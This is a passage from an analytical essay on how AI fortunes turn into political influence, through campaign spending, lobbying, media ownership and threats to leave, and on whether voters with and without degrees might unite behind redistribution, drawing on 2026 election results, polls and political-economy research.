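| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

The New York primary shows that winning a race need not bring influence over policy. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which regulates AI, and Leading the Future wanted to keep him out of Congress. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but there is little sign that it will get the policy it wanted. In South Carolina, the money may have hurt Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

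White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races, but about $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio contest, so the total is weak evidence of AI money's influence. Democrats also won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and many of the Republicans whom AI groups supported would probably have lost anyway.

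A high win rate is weak evidence of political influence if most of the candidates backed were already likely to win. Fairshake, the crypto network that AI donors have imitated, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

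Such gifts might still buy gratitude, and a large reserve might frighten politicians even if no one spends it. Researchers could test this by comparing how members of Congress who received support, or feared an attack, later vote on AI with how otherwise similar members vote, but those votes haven't happened yet. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Lobbying

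Lobbying costs much less. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double what it had spent before, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company. Anthropic's half-year total is less than 0.02 per cent of one co-founder's stake in the company.

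A small budget can still buy valuable influence. Suppose a proposed rule would cost a company $1 billion, and $3 million of lobbying cuts its chance of passing from 50 to 49 per cent. The company saves $10 million on average, more than three times what it spent, yet anyone tracking whether such rules pass would hardly notice the difference. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang similarly found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether energy proposals became law, but that the average return was over 130 per cent.

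Evidence of influence could include a bill that copies a company's draft or an official who changes position after a meeting. Studies of lobbyists' careers can show what clients pay for. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients were evidently paying for connections as well as expertise, though a connection may get them only a hearing.

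### Media and platforms

Krugman argues that great wealth has also corrupted the media, and cites Elon Musk buying Twitter and Larry Ellison buying CBS as examples. Buying a media company shows only that the owner could influence the public. To show that he did, researchers need to find that the sale changed the content, and that the new content changed what people believed or how they voted.

There is good evidence from older media that owners can change coverage and that coverage can change votes. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain compared television stations that the Sinclair group bought in 2017 with other stations in the same markets. The stations Sinclair bought moved to the right and covered more national politics at the expense of local politics. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns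 that Fox News reached earlier with those it reached later. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the vote in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which is small but enough to decide a close election.

AI companies could have a similar effect through chatbots, for example if an owner changed how a model answered questions about a wealth tax. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different versions of the model.

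### Threats to leave, and dependence on those who stay

The debate over California's billionaire tax is the best recent example of a threat to move. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax because he thought it would drive out rich residents and their businesses, and said he would support a national tax instead (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). A national tax is much harder to escape by moving, so his preference for one is fairly direct evidence that the threat influenced him. He may have had other reasons, including a possible run for president.

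The threat that billionaires would leave was partly real. According to the Hoover Institution, six left before the residency deadline and took $536 billion out of the tax base, which would have cut the one-time revenue by about $27 billion. The state had less to lose in ordinary income tax, of which billionaires pay about 2.4 per cent, according to an estimate in Boll, Saez and Zucman's *California Billionaires*. But that figure leaves out the taxes of employees whose jobs might move with a founder.

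This threat is hard to separate from campaign money. Opponents put $378.4 million into opposing the tax and supporting related measures, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million of it. An owner worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion, so a $102 million contribution would pay off if it raised the chance of defeat by just over one percentage point.

A government can favour companies even if they never threaten to leave. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials look after business because they need investment and jobs to be re-elected. The best test of this would compare how governments that depend on AI to different degrees respond to the same proposal. California's budget relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, ABC News reports. Billionaires pay little of that tax, so much of it must come from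 well-paid people below them, including technology staff with shares.

Local governments can earn tax revenue from data centres, but dependence on that revenue has limits. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

### Whose preferences become policy?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure political influence without tracking political spending. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change, and checked whether the government made it within four years.

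Middle-income support predicted policy fairly well on its own. But in a statistical model that also included affluent people and interest groups, its estimated effect was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did.

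Critics replied that the two income groups mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the model can badly underestimate one group's effect when the two groups' preferences are so closely related.

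Gilens and Page answered that many of those 185 disagreements were trivial, such as 51 per cent support in one group and 49 in the other. In an earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens had looked at proposals on which support differed by at least ten points. He found that policy followed what the affluent wanted and had almost no relation to what middle-income people wanted. Gilens and Page also argued that people who get their way only because richer people agree with them have no influence of their own.

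The data cannot separate ordinary Americans from affluent ones well enough to support the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence. Affluent people probably do have more influence when the two groups clearly disagree. Most proposed policy changes fail, even popular ones, which matters at least as much for AI. Shareholders already benefit from the rule that nobody pays income tax on a gain before selling, so they only need to prevent a change.

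The study is also a poor test of oligarchy because it uses households at the 90th percentile of income to represent the rich. Such a household had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, closer to the combined pay of two experienced teachers than to a billionaire's income. Very rich people may want different things. In a small survey of wealthy people around Chicago, published in 2013, Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright found that 17 per cent supported redistributing wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52 per cent of the general public.

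European research suggests that education has its own effect on political influence. Wouter Schakel and Daphne van der Pas found in *Degrees of influence* (2021) that Dutch policy follows the preferences of highly educated people more closely than those of others. Private money plays a much smaller part in Dutch elections, so donations are unlikely to be the main reason.

### Do workers lose leverage?

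Some writers expect AI to weaken everyone who works for a living, however much billionaires spend on politics. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare an automated economy to an oil state, whose rulers need little from their citizens and so have less reason to educate or listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that states have served people partly because they needed labour, taxes and military service from them.

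AI could give company owners more power by weakening strikes. Suppose a company sells $10 million of goods a day and pays $4 million in wages. Ignoring other costs, a strike that stops all sales costs it $6 million a day, after subtracting the wages it doesn't pay. If machines take over most of the work, so that wages are $400,000 a day and a strike stops only a tenth of sales, the cost falls to $600,000 a day and the company can hold out much longer. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after striking for 148 days, but the studios still needed them.

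Taxes could have a similar effect. Most American federal revenue now comes from taxes on pay. If income moves from wages to profits, the government will either have less money or depend more on a few large companies.

One reply is that people without jobs have the same vote as everyone else. Most Americans over 65 do not work, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

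This reply is convincing for the near future but weaker for an economy where hardly anyone works. Pensioners have younger allies who pay into the same system and expect to benefit from it, and many own homes and savings. Legal rights also depend on people to enforce them. Soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse an illegal order, and a government that replaced them with obedient machines would remove that check. Norway's example suggests that it matters whether strong institutions exist before the money arrives.

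### The power of credentialed groups

Graduates already hold most public offices. More than nine in ten members of Congress have a degree, compared with well under half of American adults. Fortune (2026) reports Oxfam's calculation that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely than other people to hold office, but they are so few that they still fill a small fraction of the posts.

Professional associations have money, members in every district and a legal monopoly to defend. The American Medical Association has spent more than $20 million a year on federal lobbying in recent years, well above Anthropic's current rate. It has long opposed letting nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision, yet more than half of the states now allow it. The association's power is mostly limited to medicine, whereas a billionaire can spend on any subject.

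Professionals sometimes side with the rich. The California Medical Association joined the coalition against the billionaire tax, although most of the revenue would have gone to health care. A health workers' union had put the tax on the ballot. The doctors and their allies worried about how the state would divide the money and what would happen to its budget if wealthy people left.

Civil servants and universities are more exposed, because they depend on government funding. The federal government cut more than 200,000 civilian jobs in 2025. Musk, who helped direct the early cuts, held no elected office. Columbia University agreed that year to pay more than $200 million after the Trump administration froze its research funding. Expertise gives civil servants and universities influence when politicians want their advice, but it did not protect them from politicians who did not want that advice.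 AI may weaken them further if politicians can get plausible advice without them.

### Do AI fortunes last?

New companies often displace old fortunes. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) reports that only 34 of the people on the first Forbes 400 list, in 1982, were still on it in 2014. Some had died, but many others had fallen behind. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and its founders are now richer than most heirs.

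Wealth can stay concentrated even when the richest people change. Krugman compares the five richest Americans of 1918 with the fifteen richest of 2025, to allow for the larger population, and finds that the 2025 group holds a larger share of the country's wealth. California's billionaires became 144 per cent richer between 2023 and 2025, according to Boll and colleagues, who credit the AI boom. One of them is Brin, whose fortune began with Google's search engine in 1998. Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, so the winners of earlier booms will gain if Anthropic displaces them.

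Owners can limit each other's influence when they want different things. Leading the Future and Public First spent millions against each other over regulation. Wealthy donors were less divided over California's billionaire tax, and the committee that opposed it also financed Proposition 42. Wallace (2026) explains in *Sergey Brin's $102 million helped sink California's billionaire tax* that the proposition's ban on new state taxes covers shares and business stakes. The ban will therefore also protect the founders of any company that displaces Google.

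## Would people with and without degrees vote together for redistribution?

The richest tenth of American households own about 69 per cent of household wealth, but everyone else could in principle outvote them. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, set out the standard theory of when a majority would do so. They predict that voters choose more redistribution as average income rises further above the median voter's income.

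### Why the middle voter should want more redistribution

In their model, everyone pays the same percentage of their earnings in tax and receives the same cash payment. Suppose the average income is $75,000 and the middle voter earns $60,000. With a 1 per cent tax, she pays $600 and receives $750. People who earn less gain even more, so a majority supports the tax.

That majority doesn't vote to make incomes fully equal because people work less as taxes rise, which shrinks the payment. If each percentage point of tax cuts everyone's earnings by half a per cent of what they would earn untaxed, the middle voter prefers a rate of about 33 per cent. If AI then raises the average income to $90,000 but leaves hers at $60,000, she prefers 50 per cent.

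Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, note that the data often contradict the prediction that greater inequality leads to larger government. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* found little support for the model in American states between 1979 and 1991. *Inequality and the size of US state government* (2021) found that states tend to have smaller governments where inequality comes from capital income, which weakens the case for expecting concentrated AI wealth to lead to more redistribution. However, the idea is hard to test in states because rich residents can leave.

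Meltzer and Richard's model contains no capital, but their reasoning applies even more strongly to wealth. Mean household wealth in America was about $1.27 million in late 2025, because the richest own so much. A flat 1 per cent wealth tax, shared out equally, would pay each household about $12,700. It would cost the median graduate household, which had about $464,000 in 2022, less than $5,000. If the tax didn't affect saving or wages, the typical graduate and the typical non-graduate would both gain from it. Conflicting financial interests are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the two groups don't vote together for such a tax.

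### How education came to divide left from right

Voters choose between parties that take positions on many subjects at once. *Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right* (Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty, 2021) uses surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2020. In the 1960s, the best-educated tenth of voters were about 15 percentage points less likely than other voters to support left-wing parties. The gap moved by roughly five points a decade, and by 2016–2020 they were 10 points more likely to support them.

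High earners, by contrast, are still less likely than others to vote for the left. The gap for the top tenth by income was about 15 points in the 1960s and is about 10 points now. (These figures compare people who are similar in other ways, such as age, religion and region. Without those adjustments, the gap has shrunk to about 5 points, because many educated left-wing voters are also well paid.) The left now has an elite of people with degrees, while the right has an elite of people with money. The study's title takes its name for the educated elite from India's caste system, in which Brahmins were priests and intellectuals.

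In the United States in 2026, approval of President Trump differed more by education than by income. In a September poll by Fox News (2026), 34 per cent of voters with a college degree approved of him, compared with 42 per cent of those without. Among white voters, the figures were 35 and 48 per cent. Approval was almost the same across income groups, at 40 per cent in households with less than $50,000 a year and 39 per cent in those with $100,000 or more.

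### How the split can protect the rich

Suppose a country has 100 voters, and a tax on the richest 10 would benefit the other 90. One party supports the tax and more immigration, and the other opposes both.

| Group | Voters | Vote on the tax alone | Vote between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richest | 10 | Against | Against the tax party |
| Graduates | 30 | For | For the tax party |
| Non-graduates who care most about limiting immigration | 42 | For | Against the tax party |
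| Other non-graduates | 18 | For | For the tax party |

The tax wins 90 to 10 when voted on alone, but the party that proposes it loses 52 to 48. Real electorates divide much less neatly, since an education gap of 10 points leaves many graduates and non-graduates in both camps. Gethin and colleagues say only that the split could help explain why rising inequality has not led to more redistribution.

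Low turnout makes the tax easier to block. Gethin and colleagues note that in several countries turnout has fallen sharply among the poorer and less educated half of voters, but not among the other half. In the earlier example, if so many low earners don't vote that the middle voter earns $75,000, she gains nothing from the tax.

Ballot measures let people vote on a tax without choosing a party, but California's billionaire tax lost to a much better-funded opposition. Party competition is therefore only one obstacle.

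Researchers disagree about why the split happened. The cultural explanation is that parties began to compete over immigration, the environment and gender, which divide people by education more than by income. Gethin and colleagues matched their surveys to party programmes and found some support for this. The correlation between a party's position on these issues and its voters' education rose from zero in the 1960s to nearly 0.5 in the 2010s. In Portugal and Ireland, where parties differ least on these issues, educated voters had not yet moved to the left.

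An economic explanation is that left-wing parties changed what they offered. They may have lost credibility on redistribution, or come to look like defenders of people who did well at school. Party programmes are not enough to test this explanation because they record promises rather than policies. Non-graduates began leaving these parties decades before the 2008 financial crisis, which counts against explanations that rely on a single event like that one. A believable plan to share AI's gains could win non-graduates back if the economic explanation is right, but if the cause is cultural, the plan would have to matter more to them than immigration does.

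### Where exposed workers live and vote

AI could change these loyalties because it threatens different workers than earlier automation did. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, scored American counties by how much people already use Claude for the kinds of work done there. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024. They were mainly urban and included Manhattan, San Francisco and Seattle's King County.

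Most of these places already elect the party that is friendlier to redistribution, so angry graduates there would mostly enlarge existing majorities. Arizona and Georgia matter more because they are swing states and among the 15 most exposed. In Fortune (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University argues that exposed suburban workers in what he calls the "Wired Belt" could decide close elections if a party offered them a convincing plan.

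The map can exaggerate the difference. Exposure ranges only from about 10 per cent in the least exposed states to 17 per cent in the most exposed places, and Muro and colleagues stress that they found only a correlation. Democrats and Republicans differ even less in how much they worry about their jobs. Bloom and Makridis (2026) report in *The Politics of AI* that 14.1 per cent of Democrats and 13.1 per cent of Republicans think technology is likely to eliminate their job within five years. Democrats use AI more at work, but that gap disappears after adjusting for education, industry and occupation.

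Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) find that places that adopted AI moved towards the Democrats in 2020 and 2024 because their economies improved and new jobs attracted educated people. This is little evidence of how graduates would vote after losing work.

Graduates who lose work could make two different kinds of demand. A junior lawyer whose firm has stopped hiring might support a tax on AI fortunes to fund payments to everyone, or she might want a rule that only lawyers can draft contracts and wills. The tax would help a care worker, but the rule would keep the price of his will at $1,000.

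### Does the threat of AI increase support for redistribution?

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews research on earlier automation, most of which finds that workers at greater risk are more supportive of unemployment benefits or redistribution. But these studies mostly compare people in different jobs, who also differ in other ways. In experiments, telling people about the risk changed what they believed about automation but had little effect on their support for redistribution. Many workers harmed by automation voted for right-wing populists, even where the state compensated them.

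Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, offers an explanation. He surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. Only 26 per cent valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits. The others cared more about purpose, company or status, and these motives were about as common among low earners as among high earners. A fifth of workers would keep their job even if offered 120 per cent of their salary to leave. Workers who cared mainly about pay were the most favourable to redistribution. Among the rest, the feeling that the political system was rigged rose more steeply with the belief that AI would damage their industry. Someone who feels this way may vote for a party that promises to restore their job rather than one that promises cash payments.

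Unlike with industrial robots, many workers exposed to AI expect to benefit from it. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that Western Europeans in more exposed jobs are less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. By contrast, *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* finds that exposure is associated with more support for the radical right in 26 European countries.

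The two studies measure exposure to AI differently, which may matter because a third, *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, finds that exposure lowers support for both redistribution and right-wing populists when AI complements a person's work. This effect has weakened over the past two decades. If AI moves from helping lawyers to replacing them, the conservatism Lall found could fade. But his results give no reason to expect graduates to revolt while most exposed workers still expect higher pay.

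Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to do three office tasks in July 2023 and encouraged a random half to use the chatbot. The ChatGPT group felt no more at risk of losing their own jobs and liked AI more, yet they expressed more support for progressive social policies and placed themselves further left. Haslberger and colleagues think this group was worried about other people. This is the most hopeful result for a coalition between graduates and non-graduates because it doesn't depend on graduates suffering first, although nobody in the study had to pay for the policies they supported.

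A larger experiment found that such effects are small and brief. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political message, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Reading a pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. Support for redistribution rose slightly whichever speech people read, including an optimistic one, so the increase probably had little to do with fear. About two months later, the speeches had no detectable effect. Almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, and around 3 per cent did.

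Battiston and colleagues also describe a study by Massimo Anelli and others that comes closer to a graduate's situation. The researchers showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. Afterwards, the workers were more supportive of regulating AI and taxing automation, but not of ordinary redistribution. This is some evidence that people who feel personally threatened will try to protect their jobs before they ask for a larger welfare state.

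### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Few American workers expect AI to benefit mainly workers. Groundwork Collaborative (2026), a liberal group, commissioned a June survey of 1,533 people in the workforce. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports that 51 per cent said the gains would go only or mostly to business owners and executives, and 6 per cent said mainly to workers.

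Majorities of both parties also think AI is regulated too little. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said there was too little regulation. The Republican figure had risen five points since early spring.

People who agree on regulation may not agree on taxes. The New Republic reports that 73 per cent of people in a poll promoted by Working Families Power, a left-wing group, agreed that AI should "work for working people, not just make billionaires richer". Few people would disagree with that, so a stricter test would be to ask about a specific tax, its cost and who would pay it, as California's ballot did.

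The people most exposed to AI are also not the people who fear it most. In the Groundwork survey, reported by Semafor, four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 per cent of those earning under $50,000. Ten per cent of the low earners thought AI would replace them, compared with 5 per cent of the high earners. In a separate Fox News poll, 54 per cent of voters in households with $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, while 60 per cent of women without a degree viewed it unfavourably. For the two groups to vote together, low-paid workers would have to persuade better-paid ones that they share a problem.

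Some non-graduates see AI as a problem for office workers, not for themselves. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, voters of both parties described skilled trades as safe, and one Republican wrote that "AI will never turn a wrench". An electrician who believes this has little reason to pay for wage insurance for displaced analysts, though he might still support a tax on billionaires.

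### The campaign against data centres

Opposition to data centres is the closest thing so far to a mass movement that crosses both education and party. A January 2026 poll, described in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, found 37 per cent in favour of a local data centre and 28 per cent against. By May, seven in ten people told Gallup that they opposed one in their area. The questions were worded differently, which may explain some of the change. But resistance to projects did grow: Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 of them, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. New York passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres in July, Democratic candidates in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania ran advertisements against them, and some Republicans quietly backed away from policies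 they had supported.

Household bills seem to be a large part of the reason. In the January poll, nearly a third of supporters changed their minds if the project added $5 a month to local households' costs. At $50 a month, only a third of the original supporters still backed it, which would be about 12 per cent of everyone surveyed.

Graduates and non-graduates can easily unite against a data centre because neighbours pay the same electricity company, whether or not they have degrees. They don't have to agree on who deserves help, or on whether a degree should be worth more. But blocking a data centre gives neither group any of AI's profits, and its developer may build it in another state. The campaign would be better evidence of support for redistribution if voters demanded a payment from the owners instead of a ban, and kept demanding it when told it would mean fewer projects.

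### When countries have taxed the rich

There is also little historical evidence that inequality by itself leads to high taxes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries in *Taxing the Rich* (2016). They found that mass war regularly led to high taxes on top incomes, while rising inequality and giving poorer people the vote did not. The top American income tax rate rose from 15 per cent in 1916 to 77 per cent in 1918, and other countries that conscripted large armies made similar changes.

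Scheve and Stasavage think people accept heavy taxes on the rich when they believe the state has treated the rich too well. In the world wars, governments conscripted young men while owners stayed at home and often profited, so campaigners called for the "conscription of wealth". This theory fits the timing of these taxes better than Meltzer and Richard's. But war also created an urgent need for money, so it is hard to tell how much the fairness argument contributed.

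Voters could come to believe that AI's owners have had unfair help from the state or the public, although AI has no equivalent of conscription. Companies trained their models on other people's writing and pictures. Data centres may raise households' electricity bills, and founders can die without anyone paying income tax on their gains. Graduates and non-graduates could both make these complaints, but they are much weaker than the claim of a soldier who risked his life, and none has yet led to a national tax.

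### What would make AI inequality last, or reverse it

AI inequality is likely to last if few people lose from it at any one time and they cannot easily see the cause. This is roughly the case today. Employers have hired fewer young graduates, and rising share prices may hide the smaller raises that older graduates have had. Inequality would be even more likely to last if displaced professionals won protection for their own occupations, because they would then have less reason to support a tax that helps everyone.

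A reversal is more likely if graduates and non-graduates lose work in the same few years, and if a party offers a benefit that both would receive, such as a cash dividend or wage insurance. That party could also be on the right. Lall describes Western Europe's populist right as increasingly favourable to welfare, and a party that combined generous benefits with limits on immigration could win over the 42 non-graduates in the example above.

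People with and without degrees would not have to unite completely to pass a wealth tax. California's billionaire tax lost with 52 per cent against it, so it would have passed if about one in 25 of its opponents had changed sides. But supporters of a new wealth tax would first have to overturn Proposition 42.

They would then have to defend the redistribution they had won. Congress cut the top income tax rate from 77 per cent at the end of the First World War to 25 per cent by 1925. A tax on AI's owners could become harder to defend over time if AI weakens workers' power to strike and makes the government less dependent on taxing their pay. A majority that acted while employers still needed most workers would have that leverage, as well as its votes, to protect the tax.
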